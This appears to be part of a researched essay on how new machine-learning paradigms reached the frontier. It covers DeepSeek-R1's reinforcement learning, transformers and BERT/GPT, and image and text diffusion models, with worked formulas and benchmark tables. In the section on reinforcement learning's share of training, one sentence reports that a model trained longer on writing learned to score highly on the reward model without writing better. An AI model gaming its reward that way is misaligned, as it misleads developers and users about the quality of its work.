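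OpenAI did not publish its training method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described one in detail four months later. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports an experiment that started from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped the usual imitation of human answers. For each question in mathematics, programming or science, the model wrote 16 answers. A simple program checked whether each was correct and in the required format. The score for each answer was

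(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the words of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. The model wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps.

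| Model | Correct on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.6% |
| After reinforcement learning (R1-Zero) | 77.9% |
| R1-Zero, taking the most common of 16 answers | 86.7% |
| R1, the final product | 79.8% |

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) records that the original January 2025 version gave 71.0 percent for R1-Zero. The score more than quadrupled with either figure. During training, R1-Zero began to write longer answers, check its own work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it examples of this. DeepSeek also trained the final R1 to imitate some written examples, mainly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.

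### How pretraining solved the exploration problem

Reinforcement learning needed a good starting point because the formula scores each answer against the average for its group. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all receive the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question. A network with random weights would almost always get all 16 wrong. A program that picks words at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce any particular ten-word sentence about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts, and a mathematical argument needs far more than ten words.

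DeepSeek's pretrained model was already right 15.6 percent of the time. If all questions were equally hard, at least one of 16 answers would be correct for about 93 percent of them. Questions differ in difficulty, and the model gets no useful signal from those far beyond its ability, but it could sometimes answer enough of the others to learn from them. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the same explanation, that the web pages and books used in pretraining contained so much mathematics and code that the model could suggest plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning only had to pick out the ones that worked.

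Pretraining thus played the same role for language that dice had played for backgammon and human positions had played for AlphaGo and *Montezuma's Revenge*. Irpan had anticipated this in 2018. He thought reinforcement learning might plausibly become a fine-tuning step on top of a faster method, starting from a reasonable prior instead of a random one. He also thought the reward might plausibly be learned from human judgements. He ended by saying that he would still answer no to the next person who asked whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, but would also tell them to "ask me again in a few years".

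Self-play can be an alternative to pretraining. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games, and became stronger than the original AlphaGo. This works in Go because a beginner can always play against another beginner, and one of them will win. But a model that cannot yet write a sentence has no equivalent opponent that would lead it towards correct mathematics.

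The DeepSeek result also doesn't show how much of the improvement was new ability. The pretrained model had seen many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so it may have learned some of its reasoning from them. The DeepSeek team concludes that pretrained models have great potential for reasoning, which reinforcement learning brings out. If so, reinforcement learning depends heavily on the incumbent paradigm.

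### Its share of training today

Reinforcement learning is now a standard stage of training. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes the usual order as pretraining, imitation of good answers and then reinforcement learning, and examines how much earlier the last stage could start.

Reinforcement learning's share of the computation is less certain, because the largest laboratories rarely publish the figures. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* reported in June 2025 that laboratories generally used little computation for it compared with pretraining. The gains were still large. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of progress in OpenAI's flagship models came from later stages of training, above all reinforcement learning.

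Cursor, which makes programming tools, disclosed that it used more computation on reinforcement learning for its model Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the underlying model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). The article claims that the same is now true at the leading laboratories. That is possible, but a specialised programming model is weak evidence for it, because programs are unusually easy to check automatically.

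The share may not keep growing at this pace. Reinforcement learning started with so little computation that early increases were easy to make. Ord estimates that matching the gain from letting a model write answers 100 times as long takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning computation. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees with much of Ord's argument but warns that there is little data on this. The lack of a reliable automatic check for some tasks is another limit. DeepSeek kept reinforcement learning short for tasks such as writing, because with longer training the model learned to get high scores from the reward model without writing better.

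### Eleven years or thirty-two

The maturation time depends on which success counts as the first demonstration and which as parity.

| Clock starts at | Years to AlphaGo (2016) | Years to InstructGPT (2022) | Years to o1 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon (1992) | 24 | 30 | 32 |
| Atari network (2013) | 3 | 9 | 11 |

The best date for deep reinforcement learning reaching the frontier is 2024, when o1, trained with reinforcement learning, achieved the best results on mathematics and programming. The whole field cared about these tasks, and other developers soon adopted the approach. Earlier, AlphaGo had become the best Go program in the world, but like the cheque reader of the 1990s, it changed little outside its own domain. InstructGPT made an existing model more useful but not much more capable.

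The start date is harder to choose. If we date neural networks from the small digit reader of 1989, we should date deep reinforcement learning from 1992, when TD-Gammon combined a neural network with reinforcement learning and played backgammon very well. That gives about 32 years. Starting in 2013 gives about 11 years, and the reason to prefer it is that TD-Gammon had one hidden layer and partly hand-designed inputs, while the Atari network was the first to learn many different tasks from raw images with the same settings.

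For much of both periods, reinforcement learning was held back by its dependence on progress elsewhere. Before 2013 it lacked deep networks and the graphics cards to train them, and afterwards it lacked a pretrained model that could produce text good enough to earn rewards. Once GPT-3 appeared in 2020, it took only two years to reach InstructGPT and four to reach o1. This was fast because reinforcement learning could build on pretraining, whereas a rival to pretraining would have had to match its results from scratch. Nobody has trained a leading language model by reinforcement learning alone, so if the standard were matching the incumbent without pretraining, reinforcement learning would still not have met it after 34 years.

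## Transformers and pretrained language models

The pretrained models that made reinforcement learning useful are transformers, a type of network that eight Google researchers introduced in June 2017. The first transformer set a record in machine translation a year after a smaller network built on the same principle first worked on a real task. Of the six cases, transformers reached the frontier fastest.

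### One word at a time

Before transformers, the standard model for translation was the recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word and keeps a summary, a list of numbers that it recalculates after each word. The usual kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. It has gates that control how much of the old summary to keep. Google's version took roughly a week to train. According to *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), it made about 60 percent fewer errors on several language pairs than the company's previous system, which pieced translations together from stored phrases.

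Recurrent networks run inefficiently on GPUs. A recurrent network can't compute its summary of the first 50 words until it has computed its summary of the first 49, so much of the chip stays idle. Information about the first word also has to persist through 49 updates to be available at word 50.

### How attention works

A transformer has no running summary. It calculates three lists of numbers for every word: a query, a key and a value. To update a word, it compares that word's query with the keys of all the words and takes an average of their values, weighted by how well the keys match. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, give the formula as

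Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables that hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, and d is the length of a key. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total of the results, so the weights add up to 1.

For example, the word "bank" in "the river bank" might have the query (2, 0, 1, 0). The first number of each value here stands for water and the second for money, although the numbers in real networks rarely have such clear meanings.

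| Word | Key | Dot product with query | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 0) |
| river | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (3, 0) |
| bank | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (1, 1) |

The weighted average is (0.665 × 3 + 0.245 × 1, 0.245 × 1), or about (2.24, 0.24). On its own, "bank" was evenly split between water and money, and now it is mostly about water.

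The computer can calculate the updates for "the" and "river" at the same time as this one, using a few multiplications of large tables, the kind of work GPUs do best. The number of steps that must happen one after another stays the same however long the sentence is, whereas in a recurrent network it grows with every word. Each update can also use the first word as directly as the last. Because attention ignores word order, the transformer adds a code for each word's position. It still generates text one word at a time, but in training the correct text is already known, so it can predict every word at once.

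A transformer's computation, like a kernel machine's, grows with the square of the number of items compared, but a transformer compares only the words within one passage. For a 50-word sentence with each word represented by 512 numbers, attention takes roughly a tenth as much arithmetic as a recurrent layer.

### The 2017 record

Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on a public translation benchmark from 2014. The BLEU score in the table measures how closely a translation matches human translations, on a scale up to 100.

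| System | English to German (BLEU) | English to French (BLEU) | Training computation for German (10¹⁸ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent network | 24.6 | 39.9 | 23 |
| Several such networks combined | 26.3 | 41.2 | 180 |
| Several convolutional networks combined | 26.4 | 41.3 | 77 |
| Small transformer | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 |
| Large transformer | 28.4 | 41.8 | 23 |

The large transformer trained for three and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs. It used about as much computation as Google's single recurrent network and scored almost four points higher on translation into German. The small transformer trained for 12 hours and beat every earlier system in German, with less than a twentieth of the computation of the previous record holder. The French result is less certain because the paper gives the large transformer's score as 41.8 in one place and 41.0 in another.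 The lower figure would put it just behind the combined networks.

A year later, Ott, Edunov and colleagues matched the German score in under five hours on eight GPUs, and reached a score of 29.3 in 85 minutes on 128 GPUs (*Scaling Neural Machine Translation*, 2018).

### How much was due to attention

The transformer was introduced alongside several improvements in training, some of which worked just as well for recurrent networks. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) added these to Google's recurrent design, along with the transformer's method of running several attention calculations in parallel. The upgraded recurrent network scored 28.5 on translation into German, and a large transformer in the same set-up scored 27.9. At this size, the new architecture on its own did not produce better translations.

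The transformer did use the hardware better. The upgraded recurrent network needed about 10 percent less arithmetic per sentence than the large transformer, but each GPU processed only 30 training examples per second, compared with 50 for the transformer. Chen and colleagues made up for this by using twice as many GPUs for the recurrent network. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024) shows that this weakness was not inherent in recurrent networks, because an LSTM can train in parallel if its gates no longer depend on the previous summary, but by the time it appeared the field had moved from recurrent networks to transformers.

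The transformer's advantage in quality over LSTMs appeared with longer texts and larger models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), LSTMs predicted words near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured how much more computation an LSTM needs to match a modern transformer. In small runs the factor was 7.9 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a better one. Extending the trend gives about 77 at the scale of 2017. They estimate that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352 at the scale of 2023. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also concludes that the transformer's benefits depend on scale.

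The factor of 352 is a long extrapolation from networks with at most 29 million weights. Gundlach and colleagues note that hardly anyone has studied how best to scale up an LSTM, so better settings might narrow the gap. But the direction of the gap is probably right, since it agrees with the results on long passages.

### GPT-1, BERT and GPT-3

Training a model to predict the next word requires only text, without the human translations needed for translation or the labelling that ImageNet required. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018), Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a transformer with about 110 million weights on more than 7,000 unpublished books, then adjusted it briefly for each of 12 language tasks. This model, now called GPT-1, set records on nine of them. It chose the right ending for a short story 86.5 percent of the time, compared with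 77.6 percent for the best earlier system.

Radford and colleagues also measured how much the transformer and pretraining each contributed. Leaving out pretraining lowered the average score by 14.8 points, more than twice the 5.6 points lost by replacing the transformer with an LSTM. The LSTM had a single layer, so a stronger one might have lost less. Other groups had already pretrained LSTMs on text, so pretraining was not new.

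*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, October 2018) changed the training objective by hiding 15 percent of the words in a text and training a transformer to fill them in from the words on both sides. The larger version had 340 million weights and scored 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of language tests. GPT-1 had scored 72.8, and the best system before GPT-1 had scored 68.9. A version of BERT the same size as GPT-1 also beat it comfortably, though it was trained on about four times as much text.

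GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, about 1,600 times as many as GPT-1 two years earlier. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it by putting a few solved examples before each question and letting it continue the text, without adjusting the model for individual tasks. It correctly answered 71.2 percent of questions in the TriviaQA trivia benchmark, a record for systems that cannot look anything up, including those trained specifically for the task. It did badly on some other tests, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

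### What carried over

The transformer could move this quickly because it replaced only one part of an existing system. Recurrent translation systems already used attention, and they already had one network to encode the source sentence and another to generate the translation. The training objective, predicting the next word of the translation, stayed the same. The Adam optimizer was already standard, as was dropout, which had helped AlexNet. Vaswani and colleagues used the same 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs as their rivals and trained on GPUs that anyone could buy. Unlike neural networks for vision, the transformer had enough data and fast enough chips from the start.

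The gain also showed in small experiments. A company or a well-equipped university group could repeat the 12-hour run to check that the method worked, and Google had released the code. Devlin and colleagues built BERT on that code and changed the design so little that they omitted a full description of it. If the benefit had appeared only in models a hundred times larger, someone would have had to fund one before having evidence that the method worked. Gundlach and colleagues warn that there may be methods whose benefits appear only at large scale, including some that do worse than the incumbent at small scale.

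Developing the transformer still took skill. Early versions only matched LSTMs. They pulled ahead after Noam Shazeer, an experienced Google engineer, rewrote the code in 2017.

The transformer was also the most successful of several attempts to get rid of step-by-step calculation. Vaswani and colleagues name three others, the Extended Neural GPU, ByteNet and a convolutional translation network, none of which became standard. The successful replacement took a year, but a forecaster who had picked one of the others in 2016 would have predicted a change that still hasn't happened.

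### Tracing the parts back

*A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first network to rely on attention without recurrence. The network classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right 86.8 percent of the time with 582,000 weights, compared with 86.3 percent for the best LSTM, which had 3.4 million. Jakob Uszkoreit worked on both this network and the transformer. The demonstration date is therefore June 2016, and parity followed in June 2017.

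Attention itself is two years older. In the first neural translation systems, one recurrent network compressed the whole sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and another produced the translation from it, which worked badly for long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, let the second network use a weighted average over all the source words, with new weights for each word it produced. The English-to-French score rose from 17.8 to 26.8. The established phrase-based system scored 33.3, although the neural system was about level with it on sentences without rare words.

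Bengio also helped start neural language modelling. In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) trained a network to predict the next word and beat the standard method, which relied on counts of short word sequences. They noted that training a model with millions of weights in a reasonable time was a significant challenge.

| Clock starts at | Years to translation record (2017) | Years to BERT (2018) | Years to ChatGPT (2022) |
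|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (1997) | 20 | 21 | 25 |
| Neural language model (2003) | 14 | 15 | 19 |
| Attention in a recurrent network (2014) | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Attention without recurrence (2016) | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The transformer, as a new architecture, took one year to reach the frontier, but comparing that with 23 years for neural networks is not quite fair, because AlexNet was also a new design within an older paradigm. Counted from Cireşan's GPU-trained networks of 2011, AlexNet also took one year. Neural language modelling as a whole took 14 years from its first success in 2003 to the transformer, or 13 to Google's recurrent translation system. The one-year figure applies to a challenger that can keep the incumbent's objective, data and tools and has to change only the network.

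### From benchmarks to wide use

Google put transformers into its translation service in 2018 and BERT into its search engine in 2019. The method therefore had commercial value almost at once, though few users would have noticed it. Language models became widely used in their own right only with ChatGPT in late 2022, five years after the translation record.

Some of that time went into making models larger and some into preference training. Caution at Google may have added a little. Uszkoreit later said that the company could have had a model like GPT-3 in 2019 or 2020, but OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, so this would have saved a year at most. Wide use took much longer to arrive than parity, so a forecaster who cares about economic effects should count this case as six years.

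## Diffusion models in images and in text

Diffusion models replace the training objective, which the transformer kept when it replaced earlier networks. Image diffusion models were first demonstrated in 2015 and reached the frontier in 2021. Text diffusion models mostly use the same transformers as competing text models, and by the end of 2026 they were faster but much less capable.

### Adding noise and taking it away

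A diffusion model learns to make images by learning to remove noise from them. The forward process, which involves no learning, adds random noise to a training image in many small steps until nothing of the image is left. A network then learns the reverse step, which turns a noisy image into a slightly less noisy one. To make a new image, the computer starts from pure noise and applies the reverse step repeatedly.

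During training the computer can jump straight to any step t of the forward process:

xₜ = √aₜ × x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) × ε

Here x₀ is the original image, ε is noise drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and aₜ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. The network receives xₜ and t and estimates the noise. The simplified training loss is the average of

(ε − ε̂)²

where ε̂ is the estimate. Take a single pixel with a value of 0.5, at a step where aₜ is 0.64. The latest forward step multiplied the pixel by 0.9 and added noise with a variance of 0.19.

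1. The random draw for ε is 1, so the noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0.
2. The network estimates the noise as 0.8. The penalty is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce it.
3. When the finished model generates a picture and meets the same noisy pixel, it removes part of the estimated noise: (1.0 − 0.19/0.6 × 0.8) / 0.9 = 0.83.
4. It adds a little fresh noise and moves on to the next step.

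The computer could also remove all the estimated noise at once, which would give (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.8)/0.8 = 0.65. But many originals are compatible with a very noisy image, and the estimate that minimises the squared error is their average, which looks blurry. Removing the noise in small steps lets the image gradually approach one of them instead.

Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, took the idea of diffusion from physics, where a drop of ink spreads through water until its shape is gone. If the steps are small enough, the reverse process has the same mathematical form as the forward one, so the network only has to learn a mean and a variance for each step. The model scored 317 bits on a measure of the probability it assigned to test images of handwritten digits, compared with 325 for a generative adversarial network,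 the method that soon dominated the field, and 349 for a perfect model. It set a record on artificial pictures of overlapping circles. It could also fill in a missing square in a photograph of tree bark by sampling from the posterior for the missing pixels given the rest.

### Five quiet years

The incumbent in image generation, the generative adversarial network, was itself new. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it in 2014. It pairs a generator, which turns random numbers into pictures, with a discriminator, which is trained to tell those pictures from real photographs. The two networks are trained against each other. When training works, the pictures are sharp, and each takes a single pass through the generator. But training often fails. Neither network has a fixed penalty that falls steadily, and the generator may learn to produce only a few kinds of picture that fool the discriminator.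 In 2018 Google's BigGAN, the best such network on ImageNet at the time, regularly collapsed late in training, and its developers used the weights they had saved before the collapse.

Few people worked on diffusion before 2019, most likely because it offered them little. The 2015 model roughly matched an adversarial network on digits, but the photographs it generated were crude. Its main strength was a computable bound on the probability of an image, which mattered less to most researchers than how good the images looked. Diffusion was also very slow. Jiaming Song, Chenlin Meng and Stefano Ermon later estimated that generating 50,000 tiny images took about 20 hours with a 2020 diffusion model and less than a minute with an adversarial network on the same graphics card.

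In 2019, Yang Song and Ermon, at Stanford, trained a network to estimate the direction in which to change a noisy image to make it more probable. This direction is the estimated noise with its sign reversed and its size rescaled, so their method is nearly the same as estimating the noise. Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel, at Berkeley, made the connection in 2020 and introduced the simplified loss. It dropped the 2015 objective's separate weights for each noise level, which put more weight on the harder, noisier images in training. They also used a better network, which was convolutional with some attention layers.

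The standard measure of progress is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. A trained image classifier converts thousands of real and generated pictures into lists of features, and the FID compares the two sets. For one feature it is

(difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

If a feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in real pictures, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5 in generated ones, the distance is (5 − 4)² + (2 − 1.5)² = 1.25. The full version covers 2,048 features and their correlations. A lower distance is better, and at zero the means, standard deviations and correlations match exactly. The distance doesn't measure whether any single picture makes sense.

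One change to the loss closed most of the 2020 model's gap to the frontier. Replacing the older weighting with the simplified loss improved its FID on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 from 13.5 to 3.17.

| Year | Diffusion model | Benchmark | FID | Leading adversarial network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Song and Ermon | CIFAR-10 | 25.3 | 14.7 |
| 2020 | Ho, Jain and Abbeel | CIFAR-10 | 3.17 | 3.26 |
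| 2021 | Dhariwal and Nichol | ImageNet, 256 × 256 pixels | 4.59 | 6.95 |
| 2022 | Latent diffusion | ImageNet, 256 × 256 pixels | 3.60 | 2.30 |

The 2020 result was close to a tie, since adversarial networks did better if they also received each picture's category, and on larger photographs of bedrooms they still led with an FID of 2.65 against 4.90 for diffusion. Diffusion models won clearly in 2021, when Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol at OpenAI used them to beat an improved version of BigGAN on ImageNet. They needed a technique called guidance, in which a separate classifier pushes every reverse step towards pictures of the requested category. Without guidance their FID was 10.9, worse than BigGAN's. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had already worked out in 2015 the mathematics of steering each step with a second distribution.

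The 2021 model also covered more of the variety in the real photographs. About 52 percent of them resembled something it could generate, compared with 28 percent for the adversarial network. People had complained for years that adversarial networks produced too narrow a range of images.

Latent diffusion, which Robin Rombach and colleagues published at the end of 2021 and presented at a conference in 2022, reduced the computation that diffusion needs. An ordinary network first compresses the image, and diffusion runs on the compressed version. In Stable Diffusion, which was built on this work, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels shrinks from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, so each step handles 48 times fewer. Two months after the first latent diffusion paper, StyleGAN-XL regained the ImageNet record for adversarial networks with a score of 2.30, and a diffusion model with a transformer inside narrowly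 beat it with 2.27 in December 2022. The record hardly mattered by then, because the image generators that reached the public that year, including DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, used diffusion.

Diffusion models therefore reached frontier parity in images in 2021, six years after the demonstration. A shortage of computing power explains little of the delay. The 2020 CIFAR-10 model trained in under 11 hours on a machine comparable to eight graphics cards, and the same run might have taken a week or two on good cards from 2015. Some of its components, such as attention layers, were developed after 2015, so 2018 is a better guess for when a small group could have built it, which suggests that neglect accounts for two or three of the six years.

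### Filling in blanks

Text has no equivalent of a slightly noisy pixel, because no word is halfway between "river" and "muddy". Some researchers avoided this problem by adding noise to the lists of numbers that represent words. The most successful approach has been to replace words with blanks. Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google tested it on real text in 2021.

Suppose the training sentence is "The river bank was muddy". The computer picks a noise level t between 0 and 1, say 0.4, and blanks out each word with that probability. This might leave

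The ___ bank was ___

The network takes all the remaining words as input, on both sides of every gap, and assigns probabilities to the candidates for each missing word. If it gives 0.5 to "river" and 0.1 to "muddy", the penalties −log *p* are 0.69 and 2.30. The total is divided by the noise level t, because at t = 0.4 only about two words in five count towards it, so the loss is 2.99/0.4 = 7.5, or 1.5 for each of the five words. BERT was trained in much the same way, but with a fixed share of the words hidden. A diffusion model is trained at every noise level up to 100 percent, so it can generate a whole passage from all blanks.

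To generate text, the diffusion model fills the blanks it predicts with the highest probability, then uses the result to fill more. It is fast because it can fill many blanks at once. An ordinary language model loads all its weights from memory for each new word but does little arithmetic with them, so much of the chip sits idle. Filling a block of 32 words does 32 times as much arithmetic each time the weights are loaded.

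Filling several blanks at once also causes mistakes. If "She was born in ___ ___" could equally well end in "New York" or "Los Angeles", a model that picks the two words separately will write "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. Filling one blank at a time avoids this but is slower.

### The compute penalty

A new method's compute penalty is how many times as much training computation it needs to match the established one. Ishaan Gulrajani and Tatsunori Hashimoto made the first careful estimate for text diffusion in 2023. Their model, which added noise to the numbers that represent words, needed about 64 times as much computation as a next-word model. In 2024, Shen Nie and colleagues measured a penalty of about 16 for masked diffusion, and people have since quoted that figure as a property of the method.

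Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, repeated the measurement with about 1,700 models. For each design, they trained seven to ten sizes of network at each of five computation budgets and plotted the lowest loss at each budget as a curve. At 10²⁰ operations, masked diffusion reached a loss of about 2.78. The curve for next-word models reaches that loss at about 7.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, so masked diffusion needed about 12.8 times as much computation.

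| Diffusion design | Compute penalty |
|---|---|
| Masked diffusion, scored as in 2024 | 17.8 |
| The same models, scored in the order they fill blanks | 12.8 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens, written from left to right | 9.6 |
| Blocks of 32, with a split network | 7.8 |
| Blocks of 16, with a split network | 6.3 |
| Blocks of 8, with a split network | 4.6 |
| Blocks of 4, with a split network | 3.0 |

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that language models work with. The drop from 17.8 to 12.8 came only from the change in scoring. The older score averages over every order of filling the blanks, including many that a model would never use. The split network has one part that reads the finished text and another that fills the blanks, whereas the usual design uses the same layers for both.

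The rest of the drop is harder to interpret, because smaller blocks bring the model closer to next-word prediction, and a model with blocks of one token would be doing exactly that. Wang and colleagues treat blocks of 8 to 32 tokens as the practical range, because a chip that serves 8 to 32 requests at a time needs blocks of about that size to make good use of its capacity. They include blocks of 4 mainly for reference, although some released models use them. The best current figure for a model that keeps most of the speed is therefore about 5 to 8. Other kinds of diffusion do worse. Wang and colleagues cite penalties of 20 for continuous noise and 23 for uniform noise, which replaces words with random other words instead of blanks.

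The penalty was also measured on small models. The largest runs used 3 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed in 2020. At that size the gap in loss was within 2 percent of the prediction from the smaller runs, which gives some reason to expect the gap to persist. By contrast, *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that models using uniform noise improved slightly faster with scale than the alternatives, and raised the possibility that they could eventually outperform next-word models. Its scaling laws were fitted to networks of at most 570 million weights, so this is a long extrapolation, and it is hard to reconcile with the penalty of 23.

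### When data run out

All these penalties apply when fresh text is unlimited. When text is scarce and the model has to train on it many times, diffusion does better. Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues found in 2025 that next-word models gain almost as much from repeated text as from new text for only about the first four passes, and diffusion models for about the first hundred. With a fixed collection of text and enough computation, the diffusion model ends up ahead. Jinjie Ni and colleagues trained a diffusion model with a billion weights repeatedly on only a billion tokens. It correctly answered 33 percent of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing gives 25 percent.

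This is probably because each pass over the text hides different words. A next-word model has to make the same predictions each time a sentence is repeated and starts to memorise the answers, whereas a diffusion model has to predict different words. Training on shifted and mirrored photographs helped AlexNet in the same way.

This could matter at the frontier, because the computation available for training has been growing faster than the supply of good text. But the advantage takes much more computation, and next-word models can cope with a shortage in other ways. They can train on text written by other models, or practise on problems through reinforcement learning, which needs no new text. No leading laboratory has announced that it is switching to diffusion for this reason.

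### Mercury, LLaDA and their successors

The first large diffusion language models appeared in February 2025. LLaDA, from Renmin University of China and Ant Group, had 8 billion weights. It scored 65.9 percent on MMLU, against 65.4 for Meta's Llama 3 of the same size, and did much better on school mathematics. LLaDA had trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The comparison is weak evidence against the compute penalty, because the two models learned from different text and benchmark scores depend heavily on what is in that text. Qwen 2.5, a slightly smaller next-word model released five months before LLaDA, scored 74.2 percent on MMLU.

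In the same month, Inception, a company Ermon co-founded, released Mercury. Inception's *The Next Step for dLLMs* describes it as the first commercially available diffusion language model. *Text Generation by Diffusion* reports that two coding versions generated 737 and 1,109 tokens per second, compared with 59 for GPT-4o mini. The slower version beat GPT-4o mini and three other small models on at least four of six programming benchmarks, but both versions lost to DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite on all six.

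Google DeepMind showed an experimental model, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025. It produced 1,479 tokens per second and was about as good at programming as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smallest models at the time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 40 percent and Flash-Lite scored 57 percent.

Mercury 2, in early 2026, was Inception's first reasoning model. The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* compares it with several small, fast models:

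| Model | Seconds per answer | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury 2 | 1.7 | 74 | 67 | 91 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (reasoning) | 23.4 | 67 | 62 | 84 |
| GPT-5 Mini (medium) | 22.8 | 80 | 69 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (reasoning) | 14.4 | 90 | 91 | 78 |

OpenAI's preview of o1 had scored 73 percent on GPQA Diamond in September 2024, so the best diffusion model was about a year and a half behind the frontier on that test.

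Google made its next diffusion model, DiffusionGemma, by converting Gemma 4, an ordinary next-word model with about 25 billion weights. It released the model in June 2026, and the announcement, *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026), advertised generation up to four times as fast. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) explains that Google retrained Gemma 4 to fill blocks of 256 tokens, using less than 10 percent of the tokens that had gone into the original. The converted model writes about 1,500 tokens per second on one chip and can still generate text one token at a time with little loss of quality. Converting a model this way avoids most of the compute penalty, but only because somebody has already trained a next-word model.

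A few months later, next-word models also gained the speed of diffusion. Liu (2026), in *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion*, added a small set of diffusion weights to a next-word model. These weights draw several tokens at once from the original model's probabilities, so the model generates text up to three times as fast with no loss of quality. The 8-billion-weight version beat both DiffusionGemma and Mercury 2 on every programming, tool-use and long-document benchmark tested.

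Inception has meanwhile built larger models. Its *Introducing Mercury 2.5* called that model, released in September 2026, probably the largest diffusion language model ever trained. In *Mercury 2.5*, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 12 points on its index of general ability, against a median of 13 for models at similar prices. It ranked 91st of 175 models on the index and second for speed. Mercury 3 followed on 19 October. It has more than 40 times as many weights as the first Mercury and generates 1,068 tokens per second. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that it beats GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 across a range of benchmarks. It runs four to eight times as fast as those models and, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Inception's Mercury 3*, costs less per word of output.

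Luna and Haiku are the small, fast models in their families. The best models in October 2026 were Claude Opus 5.5, with 58 points on the newest version of the index, and GPT-6 Astra, with 57 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Mercury's 12 points come from an older version with different tests, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, a model in the middle of the low-priced range is far from the top, and even Mercury 3 competes one or two classes below the leaders. The one reported win against a leading model is narrow. A customer of Inception found that Mercury 3 completed half of 50 web-browsing tasks, more than GPT-6.1 Sol, which was third on the index. With 50 tasks, chance can shift a result by about seven percentage points either way.

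### Why one field changed over and the other did not

Diffusion models faced weaker competition in images than in text. Adversarial networks were hard to train and failed to reproduce much of the variety in real pictures, and nobody had spent very much on them. BigGAN trained for a day or two on at most 512 processor cores. Even in 2022, training Stable Diffusion cost only about $600,000. A research group with a better idea could therefore reach the frontier on a modest budget, and a working method did not need long to catch up with improving competitors.

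In text, diffusion models have to catch up with autoregressive models, on which the largest companies in the industry spend most of their effort. Sam Altman has said that GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. The $50 million that Inception had raised by its second Mercury release would have covered less than half of that. Autoregressive models also keep improving. In September 2026, Inception compared Mercury 2.5 with GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5. When Mercury 3 came out in October, its competitors were GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

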